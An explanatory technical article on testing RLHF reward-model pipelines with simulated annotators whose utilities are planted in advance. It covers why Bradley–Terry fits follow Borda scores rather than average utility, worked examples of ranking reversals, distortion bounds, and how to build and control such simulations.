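# Testing reward-model pipelines for ranking reversals with planted utilities

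## What is a planted-utility simulation, and what does it test?

A planted-utility simulation is an experiment on software that learns from people's preferences. Chatbot developers collect judgments about which of two answers is better, train a scoring program, called a reward model, on those judgments, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the reward model scores a worse answer above a better one, later training pushes the chatbot toward worse answers, and the human data may not reveal the error. The simulation replaces the human judges with programs. The experimenter decides in advance how much each program values each answer, runs the ordinary procedure on the programs' choices, and checks whether the resulting ranking matches those values.

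### From two responses to a score

The procedure starts with a prompt, such as a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. A language model writes two responses, an annotator marks one as better, and the developer stores the prompt with the chosen and rejected responses.

Next comes the reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that turns its internal representation of the text into a single number. Developers mostly fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a rule from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The rule is then

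P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. For a record in which the annotator chose y_c and rejected y_r, the training loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)).

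The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss, which means making the recorded choices as probable as possible. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert derives the loss this way and calls the Bradley–Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

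*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions sufficient for the Bradley-Terry model to be exact rather than an approximation. Each response has a single fixed value. Each annotator perceives that value plus a personal error, and the difference between the errors on two responses follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one). These assumptions attribute all disagreement to errors in judging the same values, so they exclude annotators who want different things.

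Finally, the developer uses the scores to select responses or to train the language model. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developer adjusts the language model to raise its expected score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores. Reinforcement learning also depends on their size, although multiplying every score by the same constant only changes the penalty's relative weight. Sun and colleagues conclude that a reward model can stretch or compress the true values in any way that preserves their order, so order is the natural thing to test.

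### What counts as a ranking reversal

A planted utility is a number the experimenter assigns to a response to represent how good it is for a given annotator. A synthetic annotator is a program that labels pairs of responses using its planted utilities and a stated choice rule. The simplest rule is to pick the response with the higher utility. In the invented example below, three synthetic annotators follow this rule. Each compares all six pairs of four responses once, for a total of eighteen labels.

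| Response | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Average utility | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 9 of 9 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 of 9 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 of 9 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 9 |

Ranking by average utility gives A, B, C, D, but a Bradley–Terry fit to the labels gives A, C, B, D. The fit needs a small penalty on large scores because A never loses, so its score would otherwise grow without limit. The fitted order follows the Borda score, which is the share of comparisons won. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this for fits of this kind in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

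The pair B and C is a ranking reversal because the fitted scores order it opposite to the planted target. It is the only reversal among the six pairs, so the reversal rate over pairs is 17%. Each annotator always gives the same answer to the same comparison, so every repeat of the experiment produces the same reversal, and the reversal rate over runs is 100%. A reported "reversal rate" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies pairs or runs. When A is unavailable, best-of-n selection picks C instead of B. Annotators 1 and 2 then gain one point each and annotator 3 loses 3.5, a net loss of 1.5 points.

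Whether a ranking is reversed depends on the target. If the target were the ranking that most annotators share, the same fitted scores would contain no error, because two of the three annotators prefer C to B. Most work on this subject uses average utility as the target. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, defend this choice as the standard measure of social welfare in economics, with a justification that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. Averaging requires that a point of utility be worth the same for every annotator, which an experimenter can stipulate for simulated annotators but which is hard to verify for people.

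### Why human labels cannot reveal a reversal

If annotator 3's utility for B in the table were 2 instead of 4, that annotator would still rank the responses A, B, C, D, so all eighteen labels and the fitted ranking would stay the same. But B's average utility would drop to 1.33, below C's 1.5, and the fitted ranking would now be correct. The same dataset can therefore come from a population for which the reward model is wrong or from one for which it is right, and no analysis of those labels can tell which.

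An experimenter can look up which table generated simulated labels, but no such table exists for labels from people. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, simulates its annotators because researchers have no access to a human's true reward function. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) includes the same limitation in its formal set-up, where the reward that encodes human preferences is "never observed".

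Real annotators who barely prefer B to C will sometimes pick C, so their inconsistency carries some information about how strong their preferences are. Using that information requires asking the same person more than once. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) builds on an earlier result by Gölz and colleagues that a single comparison per user can leave the average utility unrecoverable, even with arbitrarily many users. Public datasets often lack the necessary data. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of disagreement between groups of annotators, could not use two well-known datasets because PRISM has one participant per conversation, so no two people rate the same item, and HelpSteer2 contains aggregated scores without annotator identities.

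Before relying on a reward model, developers usually set aside some labelled pairs and measure how often the model gives the chosen response the higher score. This only tests how well a model fitted to labels predicts other labels. In the original table, the fitted ranking agrees with 17 of the 18 labels, while the correct ranking by average utility agrees with only 16. Fresh labels from the same three annotators would give the same result, so a developer who picks the reward model with the higher held-out agreement will pick the one with the reversal. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because developers care about how the final chatbot behaves and accuracy is two steps removed from that.

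Held-out agreement is also hard to interpret because the labels are inconsistent. In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons that *Whose Gold?* examines, the two experts who labelled an item disagreed 50.1% of the time. Individuals are inconsistent too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% where they had first called it much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better, though the sample is small. A reward model that matches 70% of labels might therefore be close to the best possible, or it might be wrong about a minority who feel strongly. Human data mixes heterogeneity (real differences in what annotators value) with label noise (choices that go against an annotator's own values), whereas in a simulation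 the experimenter sets each separately.

### Two ways to plant the truth

One way to plant utilities is to specify them directly. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives a typical example. Each response's utility follows a normal distribution whose mean and spread the experimenters choose. Five simulated annotators vote on each pair, the reward model trains on the share of votes, and the experimenters then correlate the fitted scores with the planted means. Such simulations take so little compute that experimenters can run them thousands of times, and they can adjust every quantity. However, the responses are often little more than vectors of numbers and lack the oddities of real text.

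The other way is to take an existing reward model and treat its scores as the truth. This gold reward model labels pairs of real responses, and a new proxy reward model trains on those labels. Comparing the proxy's scores with the gold scores then shows where the proxy went wrong. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold model with 6 billion parameters; Aouad and colleagues use one with 70 billion. A gold model brings in real language, but it gives each response only one score, so the experimenter has to add more judges to study disagreement between annotators. The experiment tests only whether the pipeline recovers the gold model's ranking, so the gold scores don't need to accurately reflect the quality of the responses.

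The method comes from preference-based reinforcement learning, in which simulated robots and game-playing programs learn from comparisons between samples of their behaviour. Wilson and colleagues tested such a system on synthetic feedback in 2012. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human contractors and also a synthetic judge that always preferred the clip that earned more reward in the underlying task. They noted that a known reward function let them measure success, whereas without one they could only judge the behaviour by watching it. Lee and colleagues then built simulated teachers that make mistakes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) first tested its methods on preferences generated from a reward function hidden from the learner, then on human preferences. Gao and colleagues applied the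 approach to language models later that year, mainly because collecting human labels for all the measurements they wanted would have cost too much. More recent work, including Aiyer and Shao's, gives the simulated annotators conflicting utilities.

### Where reversals come from

Some reversals happen by chance. Suppose two responses have utilities that differ by 0.2 for everyone, so that the better one wins 55% of comparisons under the Bradley–Terry rule. The worse one has a 31% chance of winning most of 25 comparisons, and about a 2% chance of winning most of 401. Halving a small utility gap roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed for the same reliability. Sun and colleagues point out that in real preference datasets each response usually appears in a single comparison, so the reward model has to rely on similar responses elsewhere in the data. This works only if there is enough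 data. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance.

A reward model may also be unable to express the right order. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes a reward model as two parts: an embedding that turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, and a score head that turns the list into one score. Anything the embedding leaves out cannot affect the score. In an extreme case, the only feature is length and the score is a constant times length. If annotators like medium answers best, long ones next and short ones least, no constant can produce that order, because the medium answer's score always falls between the other two. More labels would not help, but a richer model would. Experimenters sometimes create this limitation on purpose. *Reward Model Ensembles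 Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is generally much larger than the proxy to mimic human preferences too complex for any finite network to capture.

Another kind of reversal persists even with unlimited data and an unlimited model. The B and C flip in the table is an example, since the labels are complete and error-free and the model can give each response any score. Aouad and colleagues give a version with only two options and annotators who choose probabilistically. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first option by 1 point and 30% prefer the second by 5 points, so the average utility favours the second by 0.8 points. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the majority picks the first option 73% of the time and the minority picks it less than 1% of the time, so it wins 51.4% of all comparisons. The fitted model therefore scores the first option about 0.055 points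 higher. More labels would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the ranking, because the loss assumes one logistic curve and the labels come from a mixture of two.

A simulation can tell these cases apart because the experimenter can add labels until the fitted ranking stops changing, then replace the network with a separate, freely fitted score for each response. Reversals that remain after both changes come from how the loss pools the annotators' choices or from which pairs they compared.

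## Why can a reward model rank responses the wrong way round even with unlimited data?

The two-option example from Aouad and colleagues in the previous section still produces a reversal when the minority's preference is weaker. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer response 1 by 1 unit of utility, and the other 30% prefer response 2 by 3 units instead of 5. Response 2 has the higher average utility, by 0.2 units (0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2). Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the majority picks response 1 in 73.1% of comparisons and the minority picks it in 4.7%. Response 1 therefore wins 52.6% of comparisons overall, and its fitted score is about 0.10 higher than response 2's.

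### Averaging after a curve

The target and the labels apply the same two operations in a different order. The target averages the annotators' utility gaps first, while the labels pass each gap through the logistic function σ before averaging. Because σ is steep near zero and flat further out, it compresses strong preferences more than weak ones. A preference of 1 unit moves an annotator's choice probability 23.1 percentage points away from an even split, while a preference of 3 units moves it 45.3 points, less than twice as far.

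The majority thus adds 0.7 × 23.1 = 16.2 points to response 1's share, the minority subtracts 0.3 × 45.3 = 13.6, and response 1 ends up 2.6 points above 50%. If σ were a straight line, a gap of 3 units would count for 69.3 points, the minority would subtract 20.8, and response 2 would win. But σ can't be a straight line here, because 50% plus 69.3 points is more than 100%, and any rule that turns unlimited utility gaps into probabilities has to flatten somewhere.

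If dᵢ is annotator i's utility gap, the target is the average of the dᵢ, while the fit recovers σ⁻¹(average of σ(dᵢ)). The two agree if all annotators have the same gap, and nearly agree if all the gaps are small enough for σ to be nearly linear. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot in general reproduce the choices of a mixed population, even when every individual follows the Bradley–Terry rule exactly.

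When the majority prefers response 1 by 1 unit and the minority prefers the other response by 3, the ranking reverses if the majority's share is between about 66% and 75%. Below that range, the minority's preferred response wins most comparisons and has the higher average utility, and above it the majority's does. A stronger minority preference widens the range. With a 70% majority, response 1 wins 51.2% of the comparisons even if the minority never picks it. The loss in average utility from choosing response 1 can therefore grow without limit while the fitted ranking stays the same.

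Aouad and colleagues also calculate each annotator's influence when responses differ in many features. They assume that each annotator's utility is a weighted sum of the features, and that the feature differences between compared responses follow a normal distribution. The fitted weights then point in the direction of a weighted average of the annotators' own weights. An annotator's influence in that average is the mean of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the annotator picks the first response of a pair. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an annotator who is undecided, 0.20 for one who picks one side 73% of the time, and 0.05 for one who picks it 95% of the time.

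Their formula implies that an annotator's total influence levels off above zero as their preferences become very strong, because doubling the strength roughly halves the influence per unit of strength. The same happens in the two-response example, where the minority keeps its 30% of the votes however strong its preferences are. Their conclusion that the fit ignores the annotators with the strongest preferences in the limit is stronger than the formula supports.

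### The fitted order is the Borda order

If there are two responses, the reward model favours whichever one wins more comparisons. It ranks larger sets, such as the four responses in the earlier table, by Borda score, which is the average probability that a response beats the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for unlimited labels, assuming that every pair is equally likely to be compared and that the reward model can give each response any score.

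The reason is short. At the minimum of the loss, the wins that the model predicts for each response equal the wins it actually has:

Σ_c σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ_c p(a, c)

Here r is the fitted score, p(a, c) is the probability that an annotator picks a over c, and the sum runs over all the other responses. Suppose a had a higher Borda score than b, but its fitted score was no higher. The model would then predict that a does no better than b against any third response, and that a wins at most half of its comparisons with b. So its predicted total for a could not exceed its predicted total for b. But a's actual total is higher than b's, and each response's predicted total must equal its actual total, so this is impossible. The argument still holds with a small penalty on large scores, because the penalty only adds a term to the left side that also rises with the score.

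The same paper gives an equivalent description of the Borda score for annotators who always pick the response they value more. Each annotator's utility for a response is replaced with its percentile among that annotator's utilities for all the responses, and the Borda score is the average of these percentiles across annotators. An annotator whose favourite response is worth 10 and one whose favourite is worth 1,000 contribute the same top percentile, so the extra 990 units have no effect.

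Borda scores and average utilities can give the same order. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that they do if annotators' deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each one (plus a mild technical condition). A response with a higher average is then more likely to beat any given rival than a response with a lower average is. Random errors in judging utilities can meet these conditions. Differences in values often don't, because some responses divide people more than others, and someone who dislikes one blunt answer will probably dislike the next. Symmetric disagreement doesn't guarantee the same order under the ordinary loss, although the sign estimator, an alternative loss covered later, relies on it.

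A reward model can reverse a pair even when the majority ranks it correctly, as a counterexample in the same paper shows. In the table, the annotators always choose the response they value more.

| Response | 60% of annotators | 30% of annotators | 10% of annotators | Average utility | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.60 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.65 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 |

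Suppose annotators prefer response A to B in 60% of comparisons, A to C in 60%, and B to C in 90%. Every majority favours the response with the higher average utility. But B has the highest Borda score (average win rate against the other responses) because it beats C so often, even though most annotators think it only slightly better than C. The reward model's fitted score for B is about 0.15 points higher than for A, which implies that B should win 54% of their comparisons, when it actually wins 40%. Without C, the reward model would order A and B correctly.

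Populations with different correct rankings can produce the same labels, as shown in the previous section. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this to prove that no algorithm that sees only anonymous comparisons can always avoid reversals. In both of their populations, everyone values response A at 0 and half the annotators prefer B. The two halves value B at 3 and −1 in the first population and at 1 and −3 in the second. B's average value is therefore 1 in the first population and −1 in the second, so the correct ranking flips while the labels stay the same. The proof uses annotators who always choose the response they value more, but the problem can remain even when annotators choose with some randomness, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

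### A simulation in one dimension

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theorem on a continuum of responses, each represented by a number a between 0 and 1. When a is below 0.8, every annotator values the response at a. When a is 0.8 or higher, half the annotators value it at 2a and the other half at 0. The average utility is a in both cases, so a correct ranking puts responses with higher a first.

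The Borda scores follow from a short calculation. Take a response below 0.8 and compare it with one drawn at random:

- It beats every response with a smaller number, which contributes a.
- One time in five, the rival is at 0.8 or above. The response then wins against the half of annotators who value the rival at nothing, which contributes 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

A response whose number a is below 0.8 therefore has a Borda score of a + 0.1. If a is 0.8 or above, the response beats everything with a smaller number for the half of annotators who like it, which gives a. For the other half, it loses to all responses below 0.8 and ties with the rest, which gives 0.1. Its Borda score is the average, (a + 0.1)/2.

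The score climbs to 0.9 just below the threshold, drops to 0.45 at the threshold and recovers only to 0.55 at the top of the range. The best response, at a = 1, gets the same score as a response at 0.45. A response a in the upper region scores lower than every response between a/2 − 0.05 and 0.8. Integrating the lengths of these intervals over the upper region gives 0.08. Either member of a random pair can be the upper one, so the share of inverted pairs is twice that, or 16%. The order is correct within each region, so every inverted pair has one response from each, and half of all such cross-region pairs are inverted.

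The researchers' trained model produced scores that closely followed the Borda curve and departed from average utility, as the theorem predicts. A developer who picks the top-scoring response would get one just below 0.8 and lose a fifth of the available average utility. The researchers also trained a variant that outputs a mean and a variance for each response. It gave high variances to responses above 0.8, where the annotators disagree.

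Besides annotators' values, the objective behind each label can be a hidden cause of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on chatbot comparisons, half of which favoured the more helpful response and half the less harmful one, without telling it which were which. They then tested it on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 52% for one trained only on the helpfulness labels. They attribute this result to Borda aggregation of the two objectives. The experiment shows that mixing labels changes the ranking, but because it had no planted utilities, it can't show how many of those changes reverse the ranking by average utility.

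### How much average utility can be lost?

Reversing two nearly equal responses does little harm, so counting reversals does not measure the harm. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) bounds the harm directly. In its model, all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and an annotator picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where a larger β means choices follow utilities more reliably. The distortion of a method is the highest average utility available divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst possible population, so the best possible distortion is 1.

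The simplest version of their result assumes unlimited data and no penalty for drifting from the original language model, so training ends with the top-scoring response. The key quantity is

D(β) = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This is the slope of the choice curve at zero divided by its average slope between a gap of 0 and a gap of 1, so it measures how far the curve departs from a straight line. If each annotator supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below D(β) when there are many responses. The ordinary procedure has a distortion of at most D(β)². For large β its distortion is at least about β, roughly twice the minimum. The formulas give these values:

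| β | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lower limit for any method | Upper limit for the ordinary procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The lower limit comes from a population whose labels contain no information. Suppose β = 5 and 19.9% of annotators give one special response a utility of 1 and all the others 0. The remaining annotators give the special response 0 and all the others 0.1. Every pair then splits 50–50, so no method can find the special response except by luck, even though its average utility is 0.199 and that of each other response is 0.080.

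More decisive annotators make the guarantees worse because, as Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) explain in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, choices stop revealing how strongly people feel as they become deterministic. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, there are two equally common types of annotator. One type values responses 1, 2 and 3 at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4. Response 2 has a higher average than response 1 (5 against 4.5), but the ordinary fit ranks response 1 higher. If the annotators choose more randomly, as though every utility gap were half as large, the fit ranks the two responses correctly.

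These limits describe the worst case. Brodkey and colleagues used human ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, and measured an average distortion of 1.28 for the worst-served group. This figure does not carry over directly to reward models, because they tested Nash learning. That method looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats more than half the time, and it achieves the lower limit D(β). The limits also depend on how the experimenter samples pairs, and the ordinary procedure has no upper limit under some sampling rules that correlate the two responses in a pair.

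### Reward models that overrule everyone

All the reversals so far involve annotators who disagree about the pair in question. If everyone prefers A to B, a reward model that can score each response independently will rank A higher, because A wins at least as often as B against any third response and always beats B. This is not guaranteed if the model's score is a weighted sum of fixed features, as it is in a typical reward model when training changes only the last layer. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that the Bradley–Terry fit of such a model can rank a response below another that every annotator likes less, even when each annotator's own ranking comes from a weighted sum of the same features.

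Their proof uses six responses, but *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that four are enough. The invented example below follows the same pattern. Annotators 1 and 2 both give the features weights of 1 and 2, while annotator 3 gives them weights of −1 and 0. Each annotator compares every pair of responses once and picks the one with the higher utility.

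| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Utility for annotators 1 and 2 | Utility for annotator 3 | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.867 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.538 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

All three annotators prefer D to C, but the fitted weights are 0.33 and 0.21, which put C above D. The second weight would have to exceed the first to rank this pair correctly. C and D have such similar features that their comparison hardly affects the loss, so the weights are largely determined by the other five pairs, all of which the annotators disagree about. On a disputed pair, a large score gap in either direction adds a lot to the loss, because it makes some annotator's choice very improbable. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to a limited budget for the size of the weights, most of which goes to comparisons that are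 common or involve large feature differences.

A more flexible model can fix any particular example, but no fixed level of flexibility is enough for every example. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or comes from a small neural network of fixed width with bounded weights. Their counterexample for polynomials of degree d uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for a linear score and 112 for degree 10. They also show that a linear model satisfies unanimity under idealised conditions, including comparisons that cover all directions in feature space evenly.

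The theorem doesn't show that such failures are common or harmful. In the table, the harm is negligible because C and D are nearly the same. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) counted the unanimous and majority preferences that a linear reward model got wrong, both in simulated data and in a real dataset that identifies its annotators. On the real data, their alternative fitting method made 16% fewer of these mistakes than the Bradley–Terry fit, so some of the Bradley–Terry mistakes were avoidable. They also found an incorrect value in the original proof by Ge and colleagues, but the theorem still holds with the corrected value.

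### Is average utility the right target?

Ranking responses against a unanimous preference is a mistake by almost any standard. The other reversals are mistakes only if the reward model should follow average utility, and there are serious reasons to doubt that it should. An average lets a few people with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such people could be dangerous. An average also needs a common unit of utility, which comparisons do not supply. Ge and colleagues argue that when people differ in their values, and are not just making errors about a shared truth, it may be better to judge a method by principles such as unanimity and respect for majorities, which need only rankings.

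Shirali and colleagues criticise Borda scores with an example that can also support this objection. In it, three equally common types of reader value short, medium and long summaries at 0, 1 and 4; at 4, 1 and 0; and at 0, 1 and 0. Short and long summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, and medium ones have 1, yet Borda scores favour the medium summary by a very small margin. They call this "mediocrity promotion", but a medium summary has some value for all three types, whereas a short or long one has none for two of them.

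They found a similar pattern in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle. Of the four answers, the one with the highest Borda score was only the second or third choice of each political group, while "not at all likely" had the highest average utility. But the researchers had to infer utilities from how often each group gave each answer, so the result depends on the common unit disputed in the objection.

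Counting how strongly people feel also gives them a reason to exaggerate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes voting procedures that remove this incentive by using only the direction of each person's preference on each question. The risk of exaggeration is not a reason to prefer Borda scores, because annotators can manipulate those too by misreporting their rankings.

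Utilitarians reply with cases in which the majority has little at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. A reward model trained on their choices would lead the chatbot to leave the grants out. Most users would gain a little convenience, but some poorer students might not learn how they could afford college. A method that ignores strength of preference cannot distinguish this from a case in which the minority's preference is as mild as the majority's.

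Formal arguments also support ranking responses by a weighted sum of utilities. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem that if a society's preferences follow the standard rules for choice under uncertainty, and the society is indifferent whenever all its members are, those preferences must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights, so treating everyone equally needs a separate argument. Shirali and colleagues add an argument specific to preference data. Choices depend only on differences in utility, so adding a constant to all of one type's utilities does not change the labels. Such a shift can change the order if responses are ranked by the utility of their worst-off type, but not if they are ranked by a weighted sum. They prove that, under mild conditions, weighted sums are the only rules unaffected by these shifts among those that score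 a response only by the types' utilities for that response. Their theorem does not cover Borda scores, which also depend on the other responses. That dependence is itself a weakness, because adding or removing a poor response can change which of two good ones ranks higher, as response C did in the earlier table.

Neither side is right in every case. Average utility gives the better answer about Pell Grants, while the medium summary is at least a reasonable compromise. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose an intermediate target, which maximises total utility subject to a limit on the harm to any individual or group. In a simulation, the experimenter knows every annotator's utilities and can score the same fitted ranking against several targets without having to settle the dispute.

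## How is such a simulation built, and how are reversals counted?

A simulation can produce reversals unrelated to how a reward model pools its annotators. The target may shift when the experimenter changes a setting, the sample may be too small, or the code may contain a bug. The procedure below fixes the target first and then varies one setting at a time, so the experimenter can tell these causes apart.

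### The procedure

1. Choose the responses and give each one an average utility. The smallest utility gap sets the difficulty.
2. Give the annotators deviations from those averages. Annotator i's utility for response x is uᵢ(x) = ū(x) + h·dᵢ(x), where ū(x) is the average utility and the deviations dᵢ(x) sum to zero across annotators for every response. Raising the heterogeneity setting h makes annotators disagree more and leaves the target where it was.
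3. Choose a rule that turns utilities into choices, such as P(i picks x over y) = σ((uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)) / T). At a temperature T near zero, annotators always pick the response they value more. At a high temperature they nearly guess.
4. Set the amount of label noise, for example a fixed probability of flipping each label. Zero is the natural starting point.
5. Decide which pairs the annotators compare, how often, and how many comparisons each annotator makes. Then generate the labels.
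6. Fit the reward model with the loss, label format and penalty that the real pipeline will use.
7. Rank the responses by fitted score, compare that ranking with the average utilities and record the measures described below.
8. Repeat steps 5 to 7 with many random seeds (the numbers that start a random number generator). Then change one setting and run all the seeds again.

Several of these steps are easy to get wrong. In step 2, the deviations must cancel among the annotators who define the target. Suppose an experimenter draws ten annotators from the earlier population, in which a 70% majority prefers one response by 1 unit and the minority prefers the other by 3. The population average favours the minority's response, but 38% of such panels include two or fewer minority members, and the average of those panels favours the majority's response. Scoring those runs against the population average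 would count sampling error as a fault in the reward model. The experimenter can avoid this by matching the panel's proportions to the population's, or by drawing a new annotator for every comparison and keeping the population average as the target.

Heterogeneity settings from different papers use different scales. In the formula above, doubling h doubles every deviation from the mean and so quadruples the variance. Aouad and colleagues also spread annotators around a fixed mean, but their scale factor multiplies the variance, so quadrupling it only doubles the deviations. Aiyer and Shao move a growing share of the population from a shared set of utilities to two opposed ones. A reversal reported at h = 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without the formula that defines h. The standard deviation of the annotators' utility gaps is easier to compare across papers.

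Doubling the temperature T and every utility leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so varying the temperature is equivalent to varying the overall size of the utilities. Temperatures that differ between annotators cause more trouble. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) multiply each annotator's utility gaps by a personal reliability between −1 and 1. An annotator at 1 follows the Bradley–Terry rule, one at 0 guesses, and one at −1 tends to pick the worse response. If annotators also have different utilities, someone with strong preferences and a high temperature can produce the same labels as someone with weak preferences and a low one, but the first counts for more in the average utility. The experimenter therefore has to specify which kind of annotator the simulation contains.

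*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) makes the simpler assumption that all annotators share one temperature. Its choice model, which comes from psychology, treats a decision as evidence drifting towards one of two boundaries, and it reduces to the Bradley–Terry rule when the experimenter ignores response times. The experimenter can also replace the logistic curve with a normal one, as in the Gaussian reward model that *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* builds on. Running the simulation with both curves shows whether a reversal depends on the exact shape of the choice rule.

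Adding unreliable annotators to a simulated panel adds labels as well as errors. Shejole and colleagues give each added spammer the same expected number of comparisons as an original worker, so that a drop in performance reflects the spammers' behaviour and not an unusual volume of labels. In another sweep, they raise the number of workers from 500 to 8,000 but hold the total at 25,000 comparisons, so the average falls from 50 comparisons per worker to about three. Performance falls because there is less information about each worker, and a larger workforce that kept 50 comparisons each might do better.

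The label format in step 6 can matter as much as the loss. Suppose five annotators judge each pair and each picks the first response with probability 52.6%. The expected vote share is 52.6%, but the first response wins the majority vote 54.9% of the time, so majority labels exaggerate the lead. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* compared majority labels with vote shares on real data. On RewardBench, a public test of reward models, majority labels raised accuracy from 71.7% to 75.9% with one training set and lowered it from 79.4% to 77.7% with another. Results from a simulation that trains on vote shares may therefore apply poorly to a pipeline that trains on majority labels.

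### Controls with known answers

Before trusting a new result, the experimenter should run the same code on cases whose answers are already known.

A homogeneous population, with h = 0 and no label noise, serves as a control. Everyone has the same utilities, so the reversal rate should fall towards zero as the number of comparisons grows. If it doesn't, the code may have swapped the chosen and rejected responses, the penalty may be too strong, or the reward model may be unable to express the planted order. The control needs a choice rule that treats all responses alike. If annotators judge some responses much more erratically than others, even a population with identical utilities can produce a reversal, because a response judged erratically beats weaker ones less often than its utility warrants.

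Passing this control says nothing about whether the code handles disagreement. A bug that ignored the deviations altogether would pass it perfectly. The experimenter therefore also needs a population that should fail, and the two-type example supplies a whole family of them. Let a share α of annotators prefer response 1 by 1 unit and the rest prefer response 2 by M units. Aouad and colleagues' calculation puts the reversal between two limits:

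(σ(M) − ½) / (σ(1) + σ(M) − 1) < α < M / (1 + M)

For M = 9, reversals should occur when the majority is between about 68% and 90%. The ranking should thus be correct at majorities of 60% and 95% and reversed at 80%. Testing on both sides of the range also exposes code that reports reversals everywhere.

The remaining control is a direct solution for unlimited data. The experimenter calculates the exact probability p(x, y) that a randomly chosen annotator's recorded label favours x over y, including any label noise, and fits the reward model to these probabilities instead of to sampled labels:

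loss = −Σ w(x, y) [p(x, y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (1 − p(x, y)) log σ(r(y) − r(x))]

The sum runs over all pairs, and w(x, y) is the share of comparisons that each pair receives. These weights must match the ones in the simulation. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if no set of Bradley–Terry scores reproduces the choice probabilities exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on how the experimenter samples the responses. A direct solution with equal weights can therefore give the wrong prediction for a simulation that compares some pairs more often than others.

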